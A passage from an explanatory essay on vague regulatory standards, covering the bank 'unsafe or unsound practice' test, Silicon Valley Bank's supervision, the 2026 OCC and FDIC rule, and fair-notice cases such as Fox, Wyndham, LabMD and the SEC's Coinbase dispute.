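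These conditions reduce the unfairness of a vague standard. A bank that honestly misjudges what is prudent will usually get an order about its future conduct and no fine. In Kaplow's terms, the order is a rule for a single bank, because it specifies in advance what the bank must do. The agency can fine the bank for disobeying it.

Ending a bank's deposit insurance is the last resort. The FDIC must first give the bank's main supervisor time, normally at least 30 days, to get the problem corrected. If the FDIC then ends the insurance, existing deposits stay covered for six months to two years, but new deposits are not insured, and the bank has to tell its depositors. Few banks could survive that announcement, so the power is too destructive for ordinary bad practices.

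Examiners rate each bank on its asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it). Section 8 also lets the agency treat a less-than-satisfactory rating on any of these as an unsafe or unsound practice if the bank does not correct the problem.

### What counts as unsafe or unsound

The best-known definition of an unsafe or unsound practice comes from John Horne, who chaired the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, then the supervisor of savings associations. He described it as any action, or failure to act, that was "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the bank, its shareholders or the insurance fund. Members of both houses of Congress read his description into the record in 1966.

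A supervisor applying this definition has to show that the bank's conduct was imprudent and could have abnormally bad consequences. It does not need to prove that the bank has lost money or probably will. The reference to "generally accepted" standards gives banks some guidance because, like the manufacturer in Korobkin's landfill example, they can look at what other careful banks do. This guidance is less helpful when most of the industry is making the same mistake.

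In *Groos National Bank v. OCC* (1978), a federal appeals court held that Congress meant to leave the "progressive definition and eradication" of unsafe practices to the agencies' expertise. On this view, Congress deliberately left the standard vague so that supervisors could respond to new risky practices without needing a new law each time.

Courts have still set limits, but these vary. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2025) lists several of the tests courts have used. In *Gulf Federal* (1981), the same appeals court called Horne's definition authoritative but required a "reasonably direct effect" on the institution's financial soundness. The Bank Board had argued that unfair contracts might make the public lose confidence in a savings association. The court rejected this argument because it would have allowed supervision without any clear limit.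 Other courts have asked whether the practice threatens the bank's "financial integrity", or creates an "abnormal risk" or a "reasonably foreseeable undue risk". The outcome of a case might therefore depend on where in the country it is heard, although all of these tests allow a supervisor to act before a loss.

### Criticism that banks treat as a command

Examiners usually get banks to correct problems without using section 8. When they find a serious weakness, they describe it in a confidential report as a "matter requiring attention". The bank's directors must then consider it and the bank must correct it, even without a hearing or an order. The practice is older than the cease-and-desist power. In 1951 the OCC was already telling its examiners that their comments on such matters were one of the most important parts of the report.

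The agencies trace their authority for these criticisms to their general power to inspect banks. Banks have good reason to comply in any case, because an examiner who sees no progress may lower the bank's rating. A lower rating can delay a merger and, through the shortcut in section 8, lead to an order. Compliance can be expensive. Some banks hire consultants at up to $1,200 an hour, and directors and staff also spend time on the corrections.

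Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defended informal warnings by agencies in general in *Agency Threats* (2011), mainly for industries where a technology or business model is new and the facts keep changing. An agency that writes a rule too early may get it wrong, and the rule may then take years to repeal. If the agency does nothing, a harmful practice may become too common to remove. A warning is quick to issue, and the agency can drop it when it learns more. Wu thought warnings were much harder to justify in a mature industry, where the agency knows enough to write a rule.

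Jerry Brito replied in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that warnings let agencies avoid the checks that make their power acceptable. An agency has to publish a proposed rule and consider objections, and has to defend an order in court, but it can often issue a warning without doing either. A firm that gives in never finds out whether the agency had the legal power to insist, but refusing risks a penalty. Officials can put the same kind of pressure on AI developers.

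Brito's objection is particularly strong in banking because examination reports are secret. Every bank can learn something about what the standard requires from a published decision, but only the bank that receives a confidential criticism learns from it. Banks can appeal within the agency, but those appeals produce much less public law than court cases would. However, unlike Rudy Stanko, the Montana driver, a criticized bank does learn what its supervisor wants before it faces any penalty.

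Wu's argument applies better to new financial products than to traditional banking risks. Supervisors have known for decades that a bank can fail by holding long-term assets when interest rates rise, so they could write a rule about it. A warning also works only if the bank expects something worse to follow if it ignores the warning.

### Thirty-one warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collected deposits from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-dated bonds backed by the US government. These bonds were almost certain to be repaid, but they lost market value as interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year, about 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

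On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and asked to withdraw about $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank.

The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor, and its examiners had been criticising the bank for more than a year. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, counted 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times the average at similar banks. These were the main steps it described:

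| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but issued no finding on them |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, including its tests and plans for a sudden loss of funding |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating and began to prepare an informal agreement requiring improvements |
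| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Had still not delivered the agreement when the bank failed |

The supervisors never issued a cease-and-desist order. Meanwhile, the bank removed protection it had bought against rising interest rates. When its own model showed too much risk, it changed the model's assumptions to make the risk look smaller. In April 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also reviewed the failure and concluded that supervisors had not escalated their actions in time.

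Section 8 probably gave the Federal Reserve enough power to do more. Under Horne's definition, it could have argued in 2021 that the bank's mix of long bonds and deposits that customers could quickly withdraw was imprudent and might lead to losses. After August 2022, the bank also had a low management rating, which the Federal Reserve could have treated as an unsafe practice if the bank did not correct the problems behind it.

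Barr's review attributed the delay partly to how supervisors worked. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, later objected that the review was limited in scope and relied on a few unattributed interviews. Her objection is a fair reason to be careful about the review's explanation, but the dates and the number of findings do not depend on those interviews.

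Waiting also made the remedy more expensive. In 2021 the bank could have sold long-term bonds at little loss. By late 2022 a sale would have turned a paper loss into a real one and alarmed depositors. The single bank in Kotowski and colleagues' model counts on a regulator's reluctance to force such a costly change.

### The 2026 definition

The OCC and the FDIC have now written their own definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. They published the final rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September, and it took effect on 2 November. It keeps Horne's requirement of imprudence but changes most of the rest:

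| | Horne, 1966 | OCC and FDIC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation | The same |
| Chance of harm, if the conduct continues | "Possible" | "Likely", unless the harm has already happened |
| Kind of harm | Abnormal risk, loss or damage | Material harm to the bank's financial condition, or a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund |

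The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin that explains the rule to banks, contrasts "likely" with "merely possible". The agencies had asked the public whether to set a minimum probability, such as 10% or 51%, but decided against any number. They also declined to define "likely" as "more likely than not" or to say how soon the harm must be likely to occur. The timing will depend on the facts, including how large the harm could be, which leaves examiners some room to take a severe but distant danger seriously.

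The new test for an ordinary order is close to the one Congress wrote for temporary emergency orders. A temporary order has always required likely harm, because it takes effect before the bank gets a hearing. The OCC and the FDIC now require likely harm, or a likely material risk to the insurance fund, even when there is time for a hearing. The emergency test is easier to meet in one respect, because the practice only has to be one that will probably "weaken the condition" of the bank.

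The agencies set a lower bar for a matter requiring attention. Examiners can issue one for imprudent conduct if material harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or if the conduct has already caused such harm. They can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law. Anything less serious becomes a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. Examiners cannot demand a plan for dealing with an observation. Even if the bank ignores it for years, they cannot turn it into a matter requiring attention unless something about the bank or its surroundings changes.

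#### The agencies' reasons

The OCC and the FDIC argue that courts have applied the old phrase inconsistently and that examiners have used it to criticise paperwork. The agencies want examiners and directors to spend their limited time on the risks that make banks fail. Banks have to take risks to be useful, and the agencies think directors should decide which risks to take as long as they act prudently. The OCC also expects the banks it supervises to save more than $100 million a year by receiving fewer criticisms.

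The agencies cite Silicon Valley Bank to support their position. Many of the bank's open findings concerned governance and processes, and examiners did not issue one on interest-rate risk, which did the most damage, until late 2022. If they had written fewer findings, they might have pressed the bank harder on that risk.

Banks gain less clarity than the agencies suggest. Commenters asked for a list of prudent practices, a safe harbour (a set of steps that would protect a bank from liability) and numerical thresholds for "material" harm. The agencies refused all three, saying that examiners must use judgment based on "objective facts and sound reasoning". They also said that the threshold for material harm will be lower for larger, riskier or more complex banks. A bank knows mainly that its supervisor now has to prove more, and it still cannot calculate in advance whether its conduct is lawful.

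#### The objections

The agencies received 36 comments. Some opponents said if supervisors step in only when serious harm is likely, they will often be too late to prevent it. Others said a bank can take excessive risks even when a bad result is unlikely, and suggested "reasonably foreseeable" harm as the test. One commenter pointed out that a large bank can cause or spread a problem without suffering much financially itself.

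In a letter published in February 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and four other Democratic senators asked the agencies to withdraw the proposal (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They argued that a test of "material" harm would prevent examiners from dealing with problems before they grow. According to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*, the senators also feared that examiners would have to ignore unlikely but catastrophic risks.

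The concern about catastrophic risks is the most persuasive of these objections. A 3% yearly chance of failure is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, but a bank that ran that risk for 20 years would have a 46% chance of failing. Because the agencies did not specify a time horizon, an examiner could argue for the longer period. The bank would reply that nobody can predict its condition 20 years from now.

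Some commenters also said that poor policies and controls give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies answered in the Federal Register that this did not match their supervisory experience, and criticised the commenters for not demonstrating the link. The agencies offered no data for their own view. The OCC accepted that a narrower test for criticism could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, lead to a bank failure. It considered this unlikely because examiners would concentrate on the largest dangers.

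The agencies had planned to apply the new definition to individual bankers too, but they kept the old standards for individuals after commenters noted that one careless loan officer can rarely do material harm to a very large bank. Under the new definition, such an officer could lose a great deal of money, escape punishment and do it again at a smaller bank. The same bad loan may therefore be an unsafe practice in a case against the banker who made it but not in a case against the bank.

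### One bank under both definitions

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, half of them long-dated government bonds. It has $92 billion of deposits, nearly all uninsured, and $8 billion of shareholders' money. It has no protection against rising interest rates and has broken no specific rule. Each percentage-point rise in interest rates reduces the bonds' market value by about 6%, or $3 billion. A three-point rise would cost $9 billion, more than the shareholders' money. The bank can keep this loss off its books if it holds the bonds until they are repaid, but it will have to sell them if its depositors withdraw their money.

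An examiner visits the bank while rates are still low. She thinks there is a 20% chance that rates will rise by three points within two years, and a 50% chance that depositors will run if that happens. She therefore estimates that the bank has about a 10% chance of failing.

Under Horne's definition, the supervisor can act now if it can show that the bank's funding is imprudent, because a 10% chance of failure is an abnormal risk for a bank. The supervisor can order the bank to sell some bonds or buy protection against rising rates, both of which are fairly cheap at this point.

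**Under the 2026 definition**, the supervisor would have trouble showing that an estimated 10% chance of failure makes material harm to the bank likely. It has a better argument based on the Deposit Insurance Fund, because the practice only has to be likely to present a material *risk* of loss to the fund, and a 10% chance of failure could be such a risk. The agencies give a similar example in the Federal Register of a bank without adequate backup funding, which might endanger the fund under stress even though its own finances were not at risk of material harm. But they also say they do not intend to find a practice unsafe because it might cause harm in combination with other events. The bank's lawyers would argue that a rise in interest rates followed by a run is such a combination.

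The examiner could more easily issue a matter requiring attention, because a large rise in rates may be reasonably foreseeable even if it is not the most likely outcome. Here is how the options compare before and after the rise, assuming that the bank's conduct is imprudent:

| | Order under Horne | Order under the 2026 rule | Matter requiring attention under the 2026 rule | Loss from selling all the bonds |
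|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates are low | Yes | Arguable | Yes, if a large rise is foreseeable | About zero |
| Rates have risen by three points | Yes | Yes | Yes | $9 billion |

Under the new definition, the supervisor therefore has its clearest case for an order when selling the bonds would bankrupt the bank. The supervisor could still make the bank raise capital or arrange emergency funding, but by then investors and lenders would want to know why the bank needed their money.

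The OCC and the FDIC say that their test for matters requiring attention could have dealt with the risks at Silicon Valley Bank, because examiners could have treated a large rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. That seems right, but the bank already had 31 findings and no order, and the new rule makes an order harder to justify. The agencies also say that failing to correct a matter requiring attention is not in itself an unsafe practice. So even if a bank ignored its examiners for a year, the supervisor could issue an order only if it could prove imprudence and the required harm or risk.

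### The Federal Reserve and the dispute over AI

The new rule would not have applied to Silicon Valley Bank, because it does not cover banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. The Federal Reserve has moved in a similar direction through instructions to its staff. Bowman, now its Vice Chair for Supervision, has cut staff and directed supervisors to focus on core financial risks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Democrats demand Fed release info on bank supervision changes* (2026). A letter to Bowman from Warren, Gallego and colleagues cites a "Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles" that the Federal Reserve's supervision division adopted in October 2025.

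A later vice chair could quickly withdraw instructions to staff, while the OCC and the FDIC would normally have to propose a new rule and take comments before changing their standard. For now, two banks with identical bonds and deposits may face different legal tests because only one joined the Federal Reserve System. That weakens the agencies' claim to have created a clear nationwide standard.

The rule was also finished just as supervisors were becoming more worried about AI. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee published a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warning that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could help criminals find and exploit software flaws. The letter also criticized the government for cutting the number of bank examiners at the same time. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the vice chair wanted directors and managers to take an active part in preventing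 cyber incidents, but also wanted oversight to vary with a bank's size and complexity. By October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

That month Warren asked the federal banking regulators to drop the limits on bank examiners. She warned that a higher bar for issuing and escalating criticism could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

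The rule still lets the agencies act on some of these risks. They say in the Federal Register that a weakness in a bank's computer systems can be an unsafe practice if it is likely enough to cause serious financial harm. Their example is a bank that runs software its maker no longer supports and is slow to install security fixes, because attackers often exploit both failings and other controls may not make up for them.

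Warren's argument is stronger for weaknesses that have not yet left a bank exposed. Suppose a bank has installed every current security fix but has no plan for installing an urgent one overnight. Its examiner may treat this as a procedural fault and make only an observation, which the bank can ignore. If attackers then use AI to exploit a new flaw within hours, the examiner will not have time to escalate to a matter requiring attention, let alone to an order, which normally takes months.

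## Fair notice and the limits on regulatory discretion

A bank that receives an order under section 8 may object that nobody told it beforehand what "unsafe or unsound" meant. Firms in many industries have made the same objection to regulators with broad powers, and American lawyers call it a lack of fair notice. The full argument has four steps:

1. The government may punish people only for conduct that they could have known the law forbade.
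2. A standard does not tell people what the law forbids if an official decides its content afterwards.
3. It is therefore unfair to punish them under such a standard.
4. It is also arbitrary to order them to stop a practice under such a standard, because the official is making up the law for the occasion.

American courts accept that punishment requires warning, but they are reluctant to find that a broad standard fails to give it. They also treat an order to stop a practice differently from a punishment.

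### Punishing broadcasters under a later policy

Federal law bans "indecent" language from radio and television, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the ban between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. In 2001 the FCC published guidance for broadcasters, under which material was more likely to be indecent if a programme dwelt on or repeated it, and less likely if it was fleeting.

The singer Cher swore once during a live awards show on Fox in 2002, and the presenter Nicole Richie swore on the following year's show. In February 2003, ABC broadcast an episode of the police drama *NYPD Blue* that showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. In 2004 the FCC announced a new policy that even a single swear word could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to all three earlier broadcasts. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, nearly $1.24 million in total, but did not fine Fox.

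In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's orders against both networks, and all eight justices who took part agreed on the result. The Court said that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires clear law so that people know what they must do to obey it and officials have precise guidance that keeps them from enforcing it arbitrarily.

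The government argued that Fox had suffered no punishment, since the FCC had not fined it and had promised not to hold the broadcasts against it later. The Court rejected this argument because, despite the promise, the FCC still had the legal power to count past offences when setting a future fine, and its published findings could hurt Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. In ABC's case, the government pointed to a 1960 remark that televising nudes might raise "a serious question". But the FCC had since decided that 30 seconds of nude buttocks in another programme was "very brief" and not indecent in context.

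The Court said that such an abrupt change would have been unfair on any subject, and especially on speech. Boutrous and Evanson, in *The Enduring and Universal Principle of "Fair Notice"*, read the decision as proof that civil defendants are entitled to fair notice whenever they face punishment. That seems right, but *Fox* was an easy case in one respect, because the FCC's own guidance had indicated that the broadcasters' conduct was probably fine. Most firms that complain about a vague standard cannot point to similar guidance.

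The Court's 2012 decision left the FCC free to revise its policy again, and did not decide whether the policy as it stood was constitutional for later broadcasts. The Court had already held in 2009 that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and has good reasons for it.

### What a firm can work out for itself

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham's data security was so poor that it was an "unfair" practice. One hotel used software from a company called Micros, and the user name and password for remote access were both "micros". According to the FTC, Wyndham also let hotels store card numbers in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points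 in its network. At least one hotel's operating system had gone more than three years without a security update.

Wyndham replied that the FTC had never published rules on data security. It argued that it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which precautions the FTC required. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

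The court explained that the amount of warning a firm can demand depends on the penalty and on who interprets the law. Criminal law requires the most warning. A civil law that regulates business fails only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". When courts had to accept any reasonable reading an agency chose, firms could demand "ascertainable certainty". The agency could choose a reading stricter than the best one, and its choice might depend on who was President. A court's reading is easier to predict because lawyers can use the same methods of interpretation as the judges.

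Wyndham had insisted at least seven times, by the court's count, that the FTC had no interpretation that judges should defer to. The judges agreed to interpret the statute themselves, so Wyndham could demand only the lower level of notice, which it had if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

The statute gives some guidance, since it treats a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Suppose a firewall would cost a hotel company $200,000 and prevent $5 million of expected fraud. Any competent manager can see that leaving it out is legally risky. If a different precaution would cost $2 million and prevent between $1 million and $4 million of fraud, nobody can be sure how a court would rule. The Third Circuit accepted that such borderline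 cases exist, but held that due process does not entitle a company to a law without them. Wyndham's case was not close, particularly after the second attack.

The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that recommended firewalls, encryption and strong passwords. In 2006 it had issued a complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, and every allegation in that complaint closely matched one it later made against Wyndham. The judges asked how a company in 2008 was supposed to know to read FTC complaints. The FTC's lawyer answered that a careful general counsel pays attention to them. The court admitted that this expectation might be unfair to some companies, but Wyndham had not claimed to be unaware of the complaints.

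Expert firms can therefore predict a good deal, as defenders of broad standards say, but they predict clear cases much better than borderline ones. Precedents should narrow the range of uncertain cases over time. According to Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, judges may draw a rule from earlier cases that treat the same facts in the same way, but the standard stays open when those cases are few or inconsistent.

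An industry can have ten years of enforcement and still have few decisions that its lawyers can rely on. The FTC began bringing data security cases in 2005, and the vast majority ended in settlements. A settlement binds the company that signs it, but no judge decides whether the conduct was unlawful. The Third Circuit agreed with Wyndham that the settlement orders were little help in working out what the law required.

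Predictability also does not reduce the other danger in *Fox*, that officials will enforce a vague law arbitrarily. A hotel company may know that it and 50 competitors have poor security, but not know whether the FTC will sue it or one of them. Wyndham barely raised this point, so the court did not consider it.

### Precise rules and evasion

If the FTC had written a list of required precautions that banned default passwords, a hotel could have changed "micros" to "micros1" and obeyed the rule without becoming any safer. Attackers also change their methods faster than agencies revise rules, so a company that had bought everything on a 2007 list might have felt entitled to ignore a new kind of attack in 2009.

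This is a good reason to keep a standard, but not to rely on it alone. The FTC could ban default passwords and also require reasonable security, just as Montana now has both a numerical speed limit and a duty to drive prudently. The hotel with "micros" as its password would then have clear notice that it was breaking the law, and the one with "micros1" could still be violating the standard.

### Making policy one order at a time

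The last step of the fair notice argument does not follow from the earlier ones. A firm that receives an order to stop learns what the regulator wants while it can still comply, so it has the warning that Fox and ABC lacked. It would have to object instead that the regulator had no proper basis for the order.

The main authority on this is *Chenery*, the case of the utility managers who had to give up the profit on their shares. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case twice. In 1943 the Court rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's order because the Commission had relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of company managers, and those decisions did not forbid the purchases. The Commission then issued the same order based on its own experience of how managers can abuse their power while a company is reorganising, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

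Together, the two decisions let an agency make policy through individual orders, but only if it explains its reasons. Courts will not uphold an order for a reason the agency did not give. In the 1947 opinion, the Court also said that agencies should fill gaps in a statute with general rules "as much as possible", but it left the choice between rules and orders to them.

Justice Jackson, dissenting, pointed out that the Court was deferring to the Commission's accumulated experience of a problem the Commission had never faced. He also objected that the Commission refused to turn its decision into a general rule. The Commission wanted to stay flexible because some purchases during a reorganisation might be harmless, so the managers of the next company to reorganise still could not be sure whether they were allowed to buy shares.

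Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers have read too much into the 1947 decision, which only four justices joined in full. They think the Constitution calls for a strong presumption against agencies making law through individual cases, the opposite of the usual view. Jackson's complaint about the next company seems more persuasive than a general presumption of this kind. Somebody has to be first when a new problem appears, but an agency that has studied the problem enough to decide one case can usually tell others something about how it will decide the next.

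### An order must say what to do

LabMD was a small medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In 2005 its billing manager installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on a work computer. This exposed a file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and medical information of 9,300 people, according to the National Law Review's *Vague FTC Order Addressing Data Security Struck Down Federal Appellate Court*. A data security firm found and downloaded the file.

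In 2016 the FTC decided that LabMD's whole approach to data security had been unreasonable and therefore unfair. It ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and to maintain it for at least 20 years. LabMD had gone out of business by then, but it appealed.

In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the Commission's order because it did not tell LabMD to do, or stop doing, anything in particular. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had broken the law.

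The court explained the problem by imagining how the FTC would enforce such an order. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD has disobeyed the order by failing to install some precaution, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC's expert testifies that it does. The order does not mention x, so the judge cannot find clear and convincing proof that LabMD violated the order. If the judge orders LabMD to install x anyway, the FTC can come back to demand y and then z, and the judge ends up helping the FTC manage the company.

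Violating an order brings a much harsher penalty than violating the statute behind it. This distinguishes an order to be reasonable from negligence cases, in which judges and juries routinely hear rival experts and decide what was reasonable. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. Once a company was under an order, however, a court could at the time fine it up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day that a violation continued, so one continuing violation could cost more than $15 million a year. An order to be reasonable would have attached this large fine to the statute's vague standard, bringing back the unfairness that the absence of a fine had avoided.

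The FTC could have written a better order. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that the FTC might have required LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. That requirement would have addressed the cause of the leak, and a judge could easily have told whether LabMD had complied.

An order listing specific precautions in 2016 would be badly out of date by 2036, while a duty to be reasonable would still cover new threats. Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, points out that the FTC's existing settlements relied on such flexible terms, and that the decision cast doubt on whether courts would enforce them. An agency can avoid some of this difficulty by specifying procedures, such as requiring a company to hire an outside tester every year and fix any critical flaw within 30 days. It can also ask to change the order later, as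 long as the company gets notice and a hearing.

Other federal appeals courts do not have to follow *LabMD*, but its reasoning matters for any regulator that hopes to restrain a dangerous practice in advance. A frontier developer could raise the same objection to an order to make its next model "reasonably safe" before release. The objection would be much harder to raise against an order not to publish the model's weights until the model had passed a named test.

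### Different remedies need different warning

The fair notice argument is usually about punishment, but a regulator or court has other ways to respond to a practice. They differ in how much a firm needs to have known when it acted:

| Remedy | What the firm needed to know beforehand | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | Little about this particular practice, but the order itself must be specific | The firm can still comply |
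| Damages that compensate victims | That it had a general duty to take care | Somebody has to bear the loss |
| Civil fine | That a court could well find its conduct unlawful | The fine is a punishment |
| Criminal penalty | What the offence was, in terms an ordinary person could understand | The firm or its managers face a conviction |

Damages need less warning than a fine because the harm has already happened. If a railroad's sparks burn a farmer's wheat, either the railroad or the farmer has to pay for the loss. The railroad may not have known exactly how much care a jury would require, but neither did the farmer, who did not start the fire. Punitive damages need more warning because they go beyond the victim's loss. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a $2 million punitive award over a repainted car, partly because BMW had no fair notice that it might face a penalty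 of that size. Weil's proposal to charge AI developers for disasters that nearly happened would also have to overcome this objection.

A regulator can use these differences to introduce a new reading of the law fairly. It first orders one firm to stop, without a penalty, and publishes its reasons. It can later fine firms that continue the practice. Congress built this sequence into the FTC Act. If the FTC issues an order against one company's unfair practice through its own proceedings, it can seek fines from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, although those companies can still argue in court that the practice is lawful. Bank supervisors also rely mainly on orders about future conduct.

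In *Fox*, the FCC did not fine Fox, but it made a finding of wrongdoing that it could have used to increase a later fine. A regulator that wants to apply a new reading without punishing anyone should therefore make sure it cannot later count the first case as an offence. Even then, the order may be expensive, as it was for the managers in *Chenery*.

### Regulation by enforcement

Critics accuse some agencies of "regulation by enforcement", which means announcing what the law requires by suing firms for breaking it. The best-known recent dispute is over the SEC's treatment of cryptocurrency companies.

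A company that sells securities to the public generally has to register them with the SEC. Securities include shares, but also "investment contracts". The Supreme Court defined these in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946) as investments in a shared enterprise from which the buyer expects to profit through other people's work. Whether a digital token fits that definition depends on how the seller markets it and what the buyer is promised.

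In 2022 Coinbase, the largest digital asset company in the United States, asked the SEC to write rules on when tokens are securities. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for running an unregistered exchange, before answering the request, then refused it that December in a single paragraph. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Demands Greater Clarity From SEC Regarding Digital Asset Regulation* (2025) lists the SEC's three reasons: existing law was workable, the agency had other priorities, and it preferred "incremental action" to settling everything at once.

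The companies had good grounds for complaint. The SEC had allowed Coinbase to list its own shares in 2021 after reviewing a document that described its business. Even experienced judges disagreed about the law, so Coinbase's lawyers could hardly have been certain of it. In July 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan held that the company Ripple had sold securities when it sold tokens directly to institutions, but not when it sold them to the public through exchanges. Later that month another judge in the same courthouse rejected that distinction.

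The SEC's defenders answered that the companies understood the law but disliked it. The *Howey* test was more than 75 years old, and courts had applied it to assets as different as whisky and chinchillas. In 2017 the SEC had published a report finding that tokens sold by an investment fund called The DAO were securities, and had warned the industry without punishing anyone. The judge in the Ripple case rejected the company's fair notice defence for its sales to institutions. The SEC can also review a company's share listing without approving everything the company does. And if firms could avoid a law by inventing a product and demanding new rules for it, they could sell the product for years while the agency wrote the rules.

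The federal appeals court that had decided *Wyndham* ruled on Coinbase's request in January 2025. Jones Day's *Unanimous Third Circuit SEC Must Justify Crypto Rulemaking Refusal* (2025) explains that the SEC did not have to write rules or prefer them to lawsuits, but that the court found its refusal "conclusory and insufficiently reasoned" and sent it back for a proper explanation. This is close to the rule in *Chenery*, which lets an agency choose its method but requires it to give reasons a court can examine.

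Judge Stephanos Bibas agreed and went further in a separate opinion. According to Gibson Dunn, which represented Coinbase, he criticised the SEC on due process grounds for failing to give "meaningful guidance". His opinion does not bind other courts. The SEC, under new leadership, dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase the next month, so no appeals court decided whether the company had broken the law or had fair notice of what it required.

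Suing a few firms is reasonable when a product is new and an agency does not yet know what a good rule would look like, but it becomes harder to defend as the number of cases grows. The SEC had brought dozens of crypto cases and studied the industry for years by the time it refused Coinbase's request. Kaplow's comparison of costs would by then have favoured a rule, since thousands of tokens raised similar questions and each seller had to pay lawyers to guess the answer. The change of leadership also shows that an enforcement policy, whether strict or lenient, gives firms little security, because the next officials can drop it without changing the law.

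### Who decides what a broad term means

When the Third Circuit decided *Wyndham* in 2015, courts often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially on technical questions, but they cannot adopt it just because the statute is unclear.

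Regulators still have some discretion. The Court said that Congress can still give an agency the power to fill in details, and mentioned statutes that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases judges decide how far the power extends and whether the agency has used it sensibly. An agency can argue that "unfair" and "unsafe or unsound" are similarly flexible. As the Eleventh Circuit noted, Congress deliberately left it to the FTC to develop the meaning of "unfair". Firms will argue that these words, like any others, have a best meaning that a judge should find.

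*Loper Bright* has a mixed effect on fair notice. A firm has less reason to worry that a new administration will adopt a harsher reading of an old statute and that courts will have to accept it. But the Third Circuit required more warning when agencies did the interpreting partly because of that worry, so firms may be entitled to less warning if judges now do the interpreting. Regulators also face more uncertainty, because an order based on a new reading may be in force for years before a court rejects it.

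### Legal certainty in Europe

European Union law has a similar principle, legal certainty, which requires laws to be clear and precise enough for people to know their rights and duties. Courts apply it more strictly when a law imposes costs or penalties. The EU still uses broad standards. Its competition law forbids companies to "abuse" a dominant position, and the treaty gives only a few examples of what that means.

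EU courts expect businesses to take advice, much as the Third Circuit did. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), companies fined for fixing the price of heating pipes complained that the European Commission had calculated the fines under guidelines it published after the cartel ended. The Court of Justice accepted that a new interpretation nobody could reasonably have foreseen cannot turn past conduct into an offence. But it held that the companies could have foreseen higher fines, because the Commission had always been free to raise them and professionals can be expected to assess such risks with care.

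The Commission can also impose a smaller penalty when a company had less warning. In 2001 it found that Deutsche Post, the German postal company, had abused its position by intercepting, delaying and surcharging mail from Britain, which it wrongly treated as German mail sent abroad to avoid German postage rates. Because Deutsche Post had acted in line with German court rulings and no EU court had yet decided the question, the Commission fined it only €1,000.

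## How a regulator can make a broad standard predictable

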